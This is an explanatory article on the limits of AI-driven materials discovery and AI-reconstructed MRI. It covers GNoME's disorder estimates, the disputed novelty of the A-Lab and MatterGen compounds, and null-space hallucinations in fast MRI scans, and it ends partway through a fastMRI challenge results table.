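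A new combination of elements may also be just a variant of a known compound. Cheetham and Seshadri give the example of TbHo₂Tm₉Co₄, which contains three rare earths and cobalt. If the rare earths mix, as they probably would, it is a version of a compound with three parts rare earth to one part cobalt, which chemists have already made with most of the rare earths.

### A classifier trained on measured crystals

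Nobody can inspect hundreds of thousands of entries this way. In *Learning Crystallographic Disorder*, Jakob, Walsh and colleagues (2025) automated part of the job by training a neural classifier to estimate, from the chemical formula alone, the probability of compositional disorder, in which different elements share a site. Their dataset contained 118,684 ICSD structures measured at room temperature and normal pressure, 35% of which had this kind of disorder. They excluded crystals where atoms are missing or move between positions.

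On the 30% of structures set aside for testing, the classifier was right 90% of the time. Always answering "ordered" would score 65%, and a simple rule based on how often each pair of elements mixes scored 75%. Jakob and colleagues describe splitting the entries at random, and many entries share a formula, so some test formulas may also have been in the training data. Accuracy on new chemistry may therefore be lower than 90%. Merchant and colleagues avoided this problem with their own network by keeping all entries with the same formula on the same side of the split.

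Jakob and colleagues then ran the classifier on GNoME's compounds. It labelled 84% of them disordered at a probability cutoff of 50%, and 80% at a cutoff of 70%. For the Materials Project, the figures were 47% and 39%. A 2025 Nature news feature gave the 80–84% as a share of the roughly 380,000 compounds that DeepMind had highlighted, but Jakob and colleagues used a larger download of 554,054 structures on the hull or within 1 meV of it.

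With the stricter cutoff, the classifier wrongly flagged just under 5% of the ordered crystals in its test data as disordered. If that error rate held for GNoME, at least 79% of the list would be disordered. It may well not hold, because GNoME's compounds tend to have more elements than the training crystals and lie in a different region of chemistry. Jakob and colleagues say this makes the estimate significantly uncertain. But the error rate would have to be much higher to bring the estimate down to the 35% they found among measured crystals.

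The classifier is a model, and its output is a prediction about crystals, most of which nobody has made. *New International Study Uncovers Major Limitations in AI-Driven Materials Discovery* (2025), a statement from the Fritz Haber Institute, where Jakob works, reports that over 80% of the materials in one dataset "showed signs of disorder", which is easy to mistake for a laboratory finding.

The classifier is valuable because its training labels came from measurements of real samples and it never uses a DFT energy, so it is not particularly likely to repeat DFT's mistake about order. It is less independent of Cheetham and Seshadri's assessment. It labelled nine of their ten random compounds disordered, but they had also relied on the ICSD, so a gap or a common error in that archive could affect both results.

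*Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (Yamazaki, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that takes an ordered crystal and searches the ICSD for a disordered "parent", a crystal with the same framework in which the elements mix. The program found a parent for only 0.73% of a sample of 50,000 GNoME crystals. Yamazaki and colleagues call this figure a lower bound. The program can find a parent only if someone has already made and recorded it, and GNoME's compounds come from parts of chemistry that few people have explored. The low figure suggests that most of GNoME's crystals aren't copies of recorded disordered ones, but it is weak evidence about how many would turn out disordered if someone made them, and so weak evidence against the classifier.

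### Candidates and furnaces

Much of this criticism matters less if the list is only a set of suggestions. Ekin Dogus Cubuk, a lead author on the GNoME paper, accepts that many of the ordered structures will probably turn out disordered, and told Nature that the tool is mainly meant to point towards compounds worth investigating. DFT has a good record in that role. Researchers have used it to predict very strong magnets and new superconductors that laboratories later made. DeepMind also told Nature that GNoME's structures had helped guide the synthesis of several previously unknown caesium compounds. Jakob and colleagues themselves call such databases invaluable, and point out that an ordered structure can give a rough idea of a disordered material's properties.

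This is a fair defence of the method, but it is hard to reconcile with the original paper's claim of an order-of-magnitude expansion in the stable materials known to humanity. The materials scientist Basita Das told Dairaghi that discovery means making the material and validating it. A prediction can lead to a new material without being correct. In one of the successes Dairaghi describes, a team led by Joseph Montoya screened three-element oxides with machine learning, tried to make six finalists and found a new compound of calcium, ruthenium and oxygen. According to Di Gianluca and colleagues, it wasn't the compound the team had predicted, though the prediction had led them to the right elements.

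The argument over GNoME now includes duplicates. In December 2025 C&EN's *Duplicate structures haunt crystallography databases* reported calls to retract the GNoME paper. The mathematician Vitaliy Kurlin and colleagues had found 1,224 pairs of exact duplicates among GNoME's structures, and estimated that more than 10% of the stable ones might be near-duplicates of existing crystals. The exact duplicates are well under 1% of the list, so the dispute is mostly about near-duplicates, whose number depends on how different two crystals must be to count as distinct. When a crystallography newsletter took up the question in February 2026, Kurlin objected in *Duplicate dilemma* that the article had used the term "crystal structure" more than ten times without defining it.

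Experiments show how often such candidates form, and the results vary enormously. Prein, O'Leary and colleagues (2025), in *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery*, chose targets from GNoME and two other databases using a model that predicts whether a compound can be made. Di Gianluca and colleagues used three databases but not GNoME's list. They also review two earlier attempts, by Gautier and by Narayan, whose teams did their own hull calculations.

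| Experiment | Candidates tried | Formed | Of those, already known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gautier and colleagues | 16 | 15 | 0 |
| Narayan and colleagues | 15 | 0 | – |
| Prein and colleagues | 16 | 7 | 6 |
| Di Gianluca and colleagues | 34 | 8 | 3 |

The teams didn't all count success the same way, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. Gautier's team worked within a single family of compounds that chemists understand well, and chose candidates predicted to be stable by a large margin. Their six purest products were at least 130 meV per atom below the hull, about five times the typical margin of the compounds Di Gianluca and colleagues made. Narayan's team also calculated each system carefully but made none of its predicted compounds, so careful calculation isn't enough.

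Di Gianluca and colleagues melted the elements together with an electric arc and identified the products from their X-ray patterns. Eight of the 34 targets formed an ordered crystal, but two of those eight did not have the arrangement predicted to be the most stable. Ten formed a disordered version of the predicted structure. In one of these, Hf₂MoIr, molybdenum and iridium were still mixed after a week at 1,000 °C.

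This experiment also tested Jakob's classifier against real samples. The classifier had given 14 of the 34 targets a probability of disorder above 50%. Di Gianluca and colleagues counted none of the 14 as successes, and nine of them gave a disordered version of the predicted crystal. In three of those nine, however, X-rays couldn't distinguish the ordered structure from the disordered one. Iron and cobalt, for example, scatter X-rays almost identically. So the classifier may have been wrong about as many as three of the nine.

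Of the 20 targets with low scores, which the classifier rated as probably ordered, 12 still failed. Nine of those separated into several other compounds, an outcome the convex hull is supposed to rule out. Something other than disorder had gone wrong, perhaps a competing compound missing from the calculation, an error in the energies or an effect of temperature.

After the experiments, Di Gianluca and colleagues found a combination of filters that would have improved the choice of targets. Eleven targets had a disorder probability below 20%, were below the hull in one database, and had no vibrations that would pull the structure apart, according to another machine-learned model. Eight of the eleven formed, and none of the other 23 did. But a rule chosen after the outcomes are known will usually fit new outcomes less well. Di Gianluca and colleagues want experiments on many more targets, especially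 compositions that nobody has examined, because most of the models, including the classifier, learned from compounds that people had already made.

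## The A-Lab and MatterGen compounds: were they new, and were they made?

Making a predicted crystal and measuring it may not settle whether the prediction was right, because a person or a program has to interpret the measurement, and the interpretation can rest on the same assumptions as the prediction. Chemists have raised this problem with the A-Lab's 2023 results and with a 2025 compound from MatterGen, a Microsoft model that generates crystal structures. Both teams published X-ray patterns of the powders they made. Other chemists reanalysed those patterns and concluded that the powders contained already known materials.

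### What an X-ray pattern shows

The atoms in a crystal lie in stacks of parallel layers. X-rays reflected from successive layers reinforce each other only at certain angles, which Bragg's law gives:

λ = 2d sin θ

Here λ is the wavelength, d is the distance between layers and θ is the angle between the beam and the layers. Instruments usually report 2θ, the angle through which the beam turns. With the copper X-rays common in laboratories (λ = 1.54 ångströms), layers 4.20 ångströms apart give a peak at 2θ = 21.1 degrees. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre. A powder contains grains facing in every direction, so a single scan picks up the peaks from all the sets of layers.

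The positions of the peaks depend on the size and shape of the crystal's repeating unit. Their heights depend on which atoms are where, because atoms with more electrons scatter X-rays more strongly. A mixture of crystals gives the sum of their patterns, often with overlapping peaks.

Chemists analyse these patterns with a method called *Rietveld refinement*. They list the crystals they think are in the powder and supply a structure for each, and software calculates the pattern that such a mixture would produce. The software then adjusts details such as the size of each repeating unit, the amount of each crystal and the size of the grains to bring the calculated curve closer to the measured one. One common measure of the remaining misfit is

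R_wp = √[ Σ w(observed − calculated)² / Σ w(observed)² ]

The sums run over every angle in the scan, and the weights w give noisy points less influence. A perfect fit would score zero.

Refinement adjusts the structures on the list but doesn't look for others. If the correct structure isn't on the list, the software finds the best-fitting version of a wrong one, which may fit very well. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, point out that different structures can give identical powder patterns. Less symmetrical structures also have more numbers to adjust, which tends to improve the fit whether or not the structure is correct. If a more symmetrical structure fits about as well, they recommend choosing it.

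### Confirming a new crystal and ruling out known ones

Leeman and colleagues distinguish between looking for evidence that a new material is present and testing whether known materials could explain the same evidence. Suppose that a powder contains either the new crystal or one particular known crystal. Then

odds after the scan = odds before × P(pattern if new) / P(pattern if known)

where the odds are those in favour of the new crystal. If both crystals would give the same pattern, the last two terms cancel and the odds don't change, however good the fit is.

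For a target made from elements X, Y and Z, this means checking compounds of any two of the elements, other compounds of all three, leftover ingredients and likely contaminants. Some of these are much more likely than the target from the start, because chemists have already made them from the same ingredients at similar temperatures.

### How the A-Lab decided what it had made

The A-Lab started with up to five recipes for each target. The robots held each mixture at its top temperature for four hours, and the X-ray scan took eight minutes. If none of the recipes made enough of the target, a planning program recorded which pairs of ingredients had reacted and what they had formed, then chose new ingredients to avoid reactions that would not lead to the target.

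For example, the first recipes for a calcium iron phosphate, CaFe₂P₂O₉, produced either glassy samples or two other phosphates that would release only 8 meV per atom by reacting further. The program found a route through a different compound that would release 77 meV per atom, and the resulting powder was 75% target.

This planning works only if the contents of each powder are identified correctly. The lab analyzed each powder in two stages. First, the neural network described earlier, which had learned the target's pattern from a DFT structure, proposed a list of crystals. According to the supplement by Szymanski and colleagues, DFT overestimates crystal volume by about 4% on average, and a machine-learned correction cut the average error to 1.8% on test structures.

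A second program then ran the refinement. Szymanski and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions and learns from rewards. They rewarded it for reducing R_wp and penalized it for crashing the software or taking too many steps without improvement. They trained it on eight X-ray patterns, all from samples of one compound, Li₂MnO₃. When they tested it on three mixtures of two other compounds, it recovered the right proportions.

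The reward depended on how closely the curves matched, so it did not directly encourage checking whether the list of crystals being fitted was right. The program could also change the dimensions of a crystal's repeating unit by up to 10% before the software reset them, which is enough to make similar crystals hard to tell apart. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, for instance, have the same structure and differ in size by only 1%, so a model of one can easily be adjusted until its peaks line up with the other's.

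The lab also tried 353 recipes for 57 targets, about six each, and stopped working on a target once the software reported enough of it in a powder. Each additional attempt gave the software another chance to report a false success. If it wrongly reported success for 5% of failed powders (an invented figure), and these mistakes were independent, six failed recipes would produce at least one false success about 26% of the time.

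People on the team were also involved at this stage, analysing the pattern by hand when the automatic refinement fitted poorly. If they suspected compositional disorder, they fitted a version of the target with some of its elements mixed, and counted the result as a success if that version kept the target's framework and overall composition.

### Forty-one new compounds, or none

The original version of *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that the A-Lab had made 41 of 58 new compounds in 17 days, which was the claim that drew attention. People then made two more, one by regrinding and reheating the powder and the other by using a higher temperature, for a total of 43.

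To check that the targets were new, Szymanski and colleagues started with entries the Materials Project marked as "theoretical", meaning the ICSD had no matching measured crystal. They removed any composition that appeared in a handbook or in a set of recipes that software had extracted from more than 24,000 publications. They later found previous reports of a few targets, but believed that 52 of the 58 had none.

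Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, publicly criticised the A-Lab paper's analysis soon after it appeared. Chemistry World (2024) reported that Leslie Schoop of Princeton then contacted Palgrave to suggest a fuller study, which became the paper by Leeman and colleagues. Leeman and colleagues examined all 43 compounds and classified the errors in the 36 samples in which the target compound made up more than half of the material.

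| Problem | Samples affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The fit is very poor, often missing strong peaks | 18 |
| The team fitted a different structure from the one predicted | 8 |
| There is no evidence that the atoms are ordered as predicted, and a disordered version is already known | 24 |
| The identification is correct, but the compound is already known | 3 |

Many samples had more than one problem, and only CaFe₂P₂O₉ had none. Leeman and colleagues concluded that none of the A-Lab's materials were new when its paper came out. CaFe₂P₂O₉ was no longer new by then because mineralogists had described a natural mineral with this composition in 2023, after the A-Lab team submitted its paper.

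A very poor fit leaves it unclear what the powder contained. If the analysis missed a disordered version of a compound, the lab may have made a known compound with the right composition. Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the measurements from published plots, so their data were worse than the originals, and they don't claim that their fits are definitive. The lower data quality matters little when a strong peak is missing from the model, but more when two similar structures could both explain the data.

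### A missing peak

Mg₃NiO₄, one of the two compounds made with human help, shows how a pattern can rule out a prediction. Magnesium oxide has the same structure as rock salt, with metal and oxygen atoms alternating in a cubic grid. The Materials Project's Mg₃NiO₄ has the same grid, but with nickel at the corners of each cube and magnesium at the centres of its faces.

Consider the reflection from layers one cube edge apart. Each cube contains four metal atoms, counting atoms that it shares with its neighbours as fractions. One nickel and one magnesium lie in these layers, and the other two magnesiums lie halfway between them, where their reflections are exactly out of step. The contributions from oxygen cancel. If *f* is the strength with which an atom scatters, the total is

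(f_Ni + f_Mg) − (f_Mg + f_Mg) = f_Ni − f_Mg

Nickel has 28 electrons and magnesium has 12, so they scatter X-rays very differently, and the ordered crystal should give a peak at 21.1 degrees. If the metals are mixed at random, every site scatters by the same amount on average, and the contributions cancel, leaving no peak. Leeman and colleagues found no peak at that angle in the A-Lab's pattern.

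They then worked out what the powder was. The repeating unit of a mixed crystal usually changes size in proportion to its composition, a rule known as Vegard's law. The cube edge is 4.214 ångströms in magnesium oxide, 4.172 in nickel oxide and 4.203 in the A-Lab's sample, so the fraction of nickel is

(4.214 − 4.203) / (4.214 − 4.172) ≈ 0.26

This is very close to the intended quarter. The recipe had produced the right composition, but as an ordinary mixed oxide that chemists have studied for decades. The corrected supplement by Szymanski and colleagues cites a 1992 physics paper on the same series of oxides, where the formula is NiₚMg₁₋ₚO, with p = 0.25 for this composition. An automated search for "Mg₃NiO₄" could easily miss that formula.

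The energies also make the mixed version unsurprising. The A-Lab team estimated that forming the ordered crystal from the two oxides would release only 11 meV per atom. Random mixing at this composition lowers the free energy by about 31 meV per atom at 1,000 °C, according to the entropy calculation used earlier for predicted crystals.

The published fit to this sample looked reasonable because the team had fitted a disordered structure, which is a different crystal from the one the DFT calculation had found to be stable.

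The evidence for Mg₃MnNi₃O₈ also counted against the predicted order. Ordering the magnesium and nickel should raise one peak from 33% to 59% of the strongest peak's height, but the measured peak was much lower than the ordered model predicted.

X-ray diffraction can't always distinguish an ordered crystal from a disordered one. The A-Lab reported a compound, Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃, with tin and antimony on separate sites. Tin has 50 electrons and antimony has 51, so they scatter X-rays almost equally, and the extra peaks from ordering are extremely weak even if the order is perfect. Leeman and colleagues showed that the ordered crystal and a disordered version reported in 1986 have almost identical diffraction patterns. They could fit the A-Lab's data with the known disordered compound plus tin oxide, and judged this the more likely explanation.

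The scan doesn't prove disorder, but it left the odds roughly where they started, in favour of a compound that chemists had already made. The A-Lab reported four other members of the same family, all of which have known disordered versions.

### The reply and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the A-Lab, replied on LinkedIn to Palgrave's first criticisms in December 2023. Chemistry World reports that he posted more data and argued that they confirmed the A-Lab had made the compounds. He accepted that a person could do a better refinement, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University who was not involved, thought the approach worth publishing at a high level. She also said that a knowledgeable person would have to analyse the data until AI systems learned to handle mixed sites.

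Nature published the correction in January 2026, nearly 26 months after the paper. The counts are easy to confuse, partly because two different sets each contain 36 compounds.

| Count | What it includes |
|---|---|
| 41 of 58 (71%) | The 2023 claim for the A-Lab working alone |
| 43 of 58 (74%) | The same, plus two made with human help |
| 43 of 55 (78%) | The same 43, after leaving out three targets with doubtful calculated energies |
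| 36 | The samples that Leeman and colleagues classified: the 43, minus seven that were less than half target |
| 40 of 57 | The original 41, minus Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈ |
| 36 of 57 (63%) | Those 40, minus four inconclusive ones |
| 38 of 57 (67%) | Those 36, plus the two made with human help |

Szymanski and colleagues removed Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈ because they had mistakenly included it in the data used to train the recipe software. The corrected paper calls compounds "new to the lab" if they were absent from that data, so this one wasn't new even in that sense.

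For the other 40, Szymanski and colleagues redid the refinements by hand and checked whether any known compound could explain the peaks attributed to the target. Leeman and colleagues had said this test was missing. Four cases could not be decided because the target's pattern was too similar to those of known compounds. For the other 36, Szymanski and colleagues reported that only fits that included the target were satisfactory. Reviewers chosen by Nature assessed this new analysis.

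This is a substantial answer to the complaint about poor fits, although the hand analysis checked the A-Lab's conclusions rather than the quality of its automatic fits. Szymanski and colleagues now say automated interpretation is generally reliable about the main component but may not identify mixtures conclusively. The two groups may still disagree about some samples. For example, Leeman and colleagues thought the supposed KMn₃O₆ was more likely K₀.₃MnO₂ or a similar known compound.

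In the correction, Szymanski and colleagues state that they count a partly disordered version of a target as a success. The correction doesn't show that the atoms are ordered as predicted. By this definition, both sides can be right about the lead compounds, because a known disordered crystal can be the only thing that fits the pattern and still count as "the target".

That is a reasonable way to judge whether a robot can make a given composition, but a weaker test of the calculation that chose the target, because that calculation was for the ordered crystal. In 2023 the team wrote that its success rate showed calculations could identify "new, stable and synthesizable materials", but the correction removed "new" and "stable" from that sentence.

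The correction withdraws most of the original claim that the materials were new. A table in the supplement by Szymanski and colleagues lists earlier work on the same or a related material for 38 of the 42 targets that the A-Lab reported making, including the four inconclusive ones and the two made with human help. One of the 38 reports came out after the team submitted its paper. The four without earlier work are CaNi(PO₃)₄, KBaGdWO₆, KBaPrWO₆ and Mn₇(P₂O₇)₄, and the table describes CaNi(PO₃)₄ as probably a member of a known family.

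The same table covers the targets that the lab failed to make. The A-Lab reported making 38 of the 44 targets that had been the subject of earlier work, but only four of the 13 that had not. Compounds that form easily are more likely to be in the literature already, so a gap is expected. But the gap makes the overall success rate a poor guide to how the lab would do with materials that are new to science.

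"New to the platform" is still a useful standard for testing the platform. A compound that chemists know but that is absent from the recipe software's data works as a held-out test, and earlier measurements can help confirm the result. The mistake was presenting the results of such tests as discoveries.

### MatterGen and TaCr₂O₆

MatterGen is a diffusion model, which starts with a random arrangement of atoms and turns it into a plausible crystal in many small steps. Its developers can steer it towards crystals with a chosen property. They trained it on the Materials Project and Alexandria, two databases of calculated crystals. To decide whether a generated crystal was new, they compared it with those databases and the ICSD.

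As a demonstration, the Microsoft team picked one prediction, TaCr₂O₆, and made a sample from chromium metal and tantalum oxide. They reported in January 2025 that tantalum and chromium had mixed in the sample, and wrote its formula as Ta₁⸝₃Cr₂⸝₃O₂, which has the same proportions. They also acknowledged the general problem that this kind of disorder poses for predicted crystals.

Juelsholt (2026) argues in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* that the compound was not new. Chemists first reported Ta₁⸝₂Cr₁⸝₂O₂, which has the same structure with equal amounts of the two metals, in 1971, and others worked out its structure in 1972. It was in the ICSD and in MatterGen's reference set. The training data also contained three calculated versions with the metals in fixed positions.

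Juelsholt attributes the missed match to disorder and to the way crystallographers describe structures. The predicted crystal had ordered metals and a repeating unit three times as long as the known one. Even the disordered version looks different from the 1972 structure at first, because its description is rotated by 90 degrees, which changes the oxygen atoms' coordinates. Once the two descriptions are aligned, the corresponding coordinates differ by 0.008 of the width of the repeating unit, less than the measurement uncertainty.

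The proportions of the metals still differ, so even a perfect comparison of shapes would have flagged a match only if the program treated both compositions as one material. Whether it should is partly a matter of definition. A *solid solution* is a crystal whose composition can vary continuously, so it contains unlimited "new" compositions. Juelsholt would count one as a real advance if nobody had considered the solid solution or that region of it before, or if the exact composition gave better properties. Chemists already knew that tantalum and chromium form a solid solution, with this structure up to about 65% tantalum. The Microsoft team was looking for a very hard material and measured a bulk modulus (resistance to compression) of 169 gigapascals, but the known compound reaches 181.

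### Atoms that didn't move

Juelsholt also disputes that the team made the composition it reported. Atoms vibrate, which weakens the peaks at high angles. Refinement software represents this with an *atomic displacement parameter*, B, and multiplies each atom's scattering strength by

exp(−B sin²θ / λ²)

These parameters were zero in the Microsoft team's published structure, which is physically impossible because it would mean that the atoms don't move at all. Setting them to zero can also distort the rest of the fit. If the model leaves out the weakening caused by vibration, the software can partly compensate by changing how much of the heavy element tantalum it puts on the metal sites.

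Microsoft had published the X-ray data, so Juelsholt could refit them, starting from the compound known since the 1970s.

| | Microsoft team | Juelsholt |
|---|---|---|
| Composition of the main compound | Ta₀.₃₃Cr₀.₆₇O₂ | Ta₀.₄₃Cr₀.₅₇O₂ |
| Chromium oxide impurity, by weight | 2% | 10% |
| Misfit (χ², lower is better) | 3.6 | 1.5 |

The refined composition is closer to that of the known compound (50% tantalum) than to that of the predicted one (33%). It also makes chemical sense, since chromium that ends up in the impurity isn't available to the main compound. Across the two components combined, about 36% of the metal atoms are tantalum, near the third that the target required. But the Microsoft team's figures give about 32%, so these totals don't show which account is right. For the same reason, measuring the average composition of the whole sample would do little to separate the two accounts,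 and the shape of the X-ray pattern is needed to do so.

The new figure isn't certain either. Juelsholt got physically sensible displacement values only by adding a correction for a feature of the instrument, which the Microsoft team had not described, and recommends measuring the sample again. But Juelsholt still got about 41% tantalum after fixing the displacement parameters at a much lower value, so the reported composition looks unlikely.

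One compound is also little evidence for judging a whole model. Juelsholt looked for other known materials among MatterGen's public predictions and found only some iron-based oxides, which the Microsoft team had already described as likely ordered versions of disordered crystals. Juelsholt did not contact the team before publishing, so the article doesn't include the team's side.

### What the checks shared with the predictions

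The Materials Project supplied the A-Lab's targets, the structures that its software looked for in the X-ray patterns, and the "theoretical" label that helped to establish novelty. Leeman and colleagues point out that this database contains no compositionally disordered compounds. A disordered crystal could therefore appear as an ordered prediction, pass the novelty check because nothing in the database matched it, and then fit the ordered model well enough to be accepted. Because none of these steps accounted for disorder, passing all of them added little evidence about whether a crystal was disordered.

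The reference set for MatterGen's novelty check included the ICSD, which the model had not trained on. The set contained the relevant entry, but the comparison didn't match it to an ordered prediction with a slightly different composition. An outside database helps only if the comparison program can match different descriptions of the same material. The refinement then reproduced the composition that the team had set out to make, with displacement values that should have been a warning.

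In both cases, outsiders found the problems by checking evidence that did not come from the predictions. They used X-ray patterns to determine what was in the powders, and the ICSD and papers from as far back as the 1970s to find out what chemists had already made. They also knew which metals tend to mix, which told them which alternatives to test. To test them, they needed the published measurements, which in the A-Lab's case they had to recover from plots.

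Human involvement alone wasn't enough. People on the A-Lab team had fitted some of the disordered structures by hand before the first paper, and the displacement values of zero passed peer review. The critics added a direct comparison between the claimed compound and the known ones that might explain the same data.

That comparison is slow. The A-Lab produced its results in 17 days, and the correction took more than two years. According to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* (2026), the lab now works at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher, and an AI agent interprets the results and proposes the next experiments. Checking every pattern by hand is hard to sustain at that rate. Szymanski and colleagues suggest better software for detecting impurities and other instruments, such as electron microscopes and mass spectrometers. These instruments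 could supply evidence that an X-ray pattern lacks, which better software could not.

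## False and missing anatomy in AI-reconstructed MRI scans

The A-Lab's critics could refit its X-ray patterns because the instrument had recorded each pattern in full. A fast MRI scan deliberately skips much of the measurement, and a neural network fills the gap with what it learned from earlier patients. The ground truth is the patient's anatomy, though in practice an image from a full scan stands in for it.

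A *hallucination* in an AI-reconstructed scan is a plausible but false structure, or the loss of a real one. Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, point out that radiologists can often recognise older kinds of scanner error, such as the distortion around a metal implant. A false blood vessel is harder to spot because it looks like a real one.

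### What a fast scan leaves out

An MRI scanner doesn't record an image directly. It measures how strongly the image contains each of many wave patterns. Broad waves carry the overall shapes and contrast, and fine waves carry edges and small details. The scanner collects these measurements in rows called lines, and a calculation called the Fourier transform turns a full set of lines into an image. In symbols,

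y = Ax + noise

where x is the image as a list of pixel values, A is what the scanner does to it, and y is the list of measurements.

The hardware limits how fast a scanner can collect lines, so the main way to shorten a scan is to collect fewer of them. At fourfold acceleration, a scan that would need 320 lines collects 80. If the software fills in the missing lines with zeros, the image is blurred or shows faint copies of the anatomy in the wrong places, an effect called *aliasing*.

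*Compressed sensing*, the leading method before neural networks, looks for an image that roughly fits the measurements and is simple enough that a few numbers describe most of it. A neural network learns from examples instead. Engineers take full scans, delete most of the lines and train the network to recover the full-scan image from the rest. *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing* (Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel, 2021) gives the squared difference between the network's image and the full-scan image as a typical training objective.

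### Changes that leave no trace in the data

The *null space* of a scan contains every change n to the image for which An = 0. Adding n to an image x leaves the measurements the same, because A(x + n) = Ax + An = Ax. A scan with a single receiver coil and fourfold acceleration does not measure three-quarters of the wave patterns, and any combination of those patterns is in the null space.

Suppose an image has only two pixels and the scanner measures only their sum. If the reading is 4, the pixels could be (3, 1) or (2, 2). The difference between these images is (1, −1), whose entries sum to zero, so it is in the null space.

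Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2020), in *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction*, use this idea to define hallucinations exactly. They split any image into two parts:

measured part = A⁺Ax

null part = x − A⁺Ax

Here A⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which turns measurements back into an image without adding other information. In the two-pixel example, it divides the sum evenly between the pixels. If the true image is (3, 1), its measured part is (2, 2) and its null part is (1, −1). If a network returns (1, 3), the measured part is again (2, 2), but the null part is (−1, 1). The hallucination map is the network's null part minus the true one, or (−2, 2), which means the first pixel is too dark by 2 and the second is too bright by 2.

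Bhadra and colleagues count an error as a hallucination only at pixels where the reconstruction put something into the null part. By this definition, the image (2, 2) contains no hallucination, although it is also wrong. They map errors in the measured part separately, by comparing the image with A⁺y. Anyone can calculate that map from the scan, but the null-space map requires the true image.

In practice, scanners have several receiver coils, each most sensitive to the tissue near it. Darestani and colleagues write the measurement from coil i as

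yᵢ = MFSᵢx + noise

where Sᵢ is the coil's sensitivity at each point, F is the Fourier transform and M keeps only the lines that the scanner collects. Extra coils shrink the gap. If a second coil picks up the second pixel at half strength, it reads 3.5 for (3, 1) and 3 for (2, 2), which settles the matter.

A second coil helps less if it is similar to the first. If it picks up the second pixel at 95% strength, it reads 3.95 for one image and 3.90 for the other, and a little noise would hide the difference. Bhadra and colleagues therefore also include in the null space any pattern that the scanner records too weakly to recover reliably.

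Knoll, Murrell and colleagues (2020), in *Advancing machine learning for MR image reconstruction with an open competition*, show how much the number of coils matters. In their 2019 fastMRI challenge, teams reconstructed knee scans from which most of the measured lines had been deleted. With 15 coils and eightfold acceleration, there are nominally more measurements than unknowns, but the coils overlap too much for the measurements to determine the image. Still, the worst 15-coil entry at eightfold acceleration scored 0.874 for similarity to the full scan, while the best single-coil entry at fourfold acceleration scored 0.754. The two tracks used different reference images, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large.

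### Checking the image against its own scan, or against another network

An obvious test of a finished image is to apply A to it and compare the result with the measurements. This detects images that contradict the measurements but misses errors in the null space of A, because a false structure there doesn't change the result.

The test is even weaker for many networks. Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues (2021), in *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction*, found that the leading designs include a step that adjusts the image to fit the measurements more closely. This step is good practice because it removes errors that the data can expose, but it also makes the image fit the data whether or not the network filled in the missing data correctly.

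Checking the image against a second network's output can fail because both networks may make the same error. In the two-pixel example, suppose that 90% of earlier patients with a sum of 4 had the image (3, 1) and 10% had (1, 3). A network trained on squared error does best by returning the average, (2.8, 1.2). For a patient whose true image is (1, 3), this replaces an unusual bright spot with something close to the usual anatomy. A second network trained on similar patients will learn roughly the same average, so the two images will agree closely even though both are wrong.

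Real networks have missed the same details. In one knee from the 2019 challenge, a full scan showed a small bone spur that was invisible in all four finalists' images at fourfold acceleration. Their networks differed in design but had the same training data. In another knee, at eightfold acceleration, all four finalists' images lost most signs of a torn meniscus, an injury that can require surgery.

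Shared training data may not be the cause. Knoll and colleagues also reconstructed these knees with compressed sensing, using the full scans to choose its best setting, and it lost the spur and the tear too. The details were probably lost because of the missing lines. Within each track, the finalists also did worst on the same patient, whose scan was unusually noisy. The software experiments showed the same effect, as some faults were hard for everyone to find.

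Darestani and colleagues used one network to pick out the 100 hardest of 995 images, then tried four other methods on them: two trained networks, compressed sensing, and a network fitted to each scan without any training data. All four lost a similar amount of accuracy. Changing the method therefore doesn't make the errors independent when the scan itself is difficult.

When Darestani and colleagues moved a small bright square around a test image, each method had trouble reproducing it in particular regions, and these regions weren't the same for every method. So it's a useful warning when two reconstructions disagree, even though agreement is only weak reassurance that they're correct.

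A fault in the measurements can also mislead every method at once. Bhadra and colleagues added errors to simulated scans and reconstructed them with a trained network and two methods that use no training images. In one brain image, all three produced the same false structure. It came from the corrupted data rather than from assumptions about brains built into the methods, so it wasn't a hallucination by the definition above. A radiologist looking at the three images could not have told where the structure came from.

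The same study shows that a network's reliability depends heavily on which patients' scans it was trained on. The network was trained on 2,500 images of adult brains, and it hallucinated less than the two untrained methods on scans of other adults. That advantage largely disappeared on scans of children who had undergone epilepsy surgery, and false structures appeared in its images. The children's scans also came from different machines, so age and surgery may not fully explain the difference.

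### The 2020 fastMRI challenge

The largest public test of these methods used knee scans at first and brain scans later. For the brain test, researchers at New York University and Facebook AI Research released data from thousands of scans. For 894 others, they gave the competing teams only some of the measured lines and compared the teams' images with the full scans. One track used fourfold acceleration and another eightfold. A third, called Transfer, used fourfold acceleration on scans from GE and Philips machines, although the teams could train only on Siemens data.

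Muckley and colleagues ranked the entries by the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images through a small window that slides across them. For each position,

SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + c₁)(2σ₁₂ + c₂) / ((μ₁² + μ₂² + c₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + c₂))

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average brightness in the two windows, σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances, σ₁₂ measures how much the brightness in the two windows varies together, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that keep the division stable. The score for an image is the average over all window positions, and identical images score 1.

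Six radiologists evaluated images from the top three teams in each track. For six patients per track, they ranked the three images by how well each showed the disease or other abnormality, with the full scan for comparison. They didn't know which team had made which image.

| Track | Team | SSIM | Average rank from radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold | AIRS Medical | 0.964 | 1.36 |
| | ATB | 0.960 | 2.22 |
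| | Neurospin | 0.959 | 1.94 |
| Eightfold | AIRS Medical | 0.952 | 1.28 |
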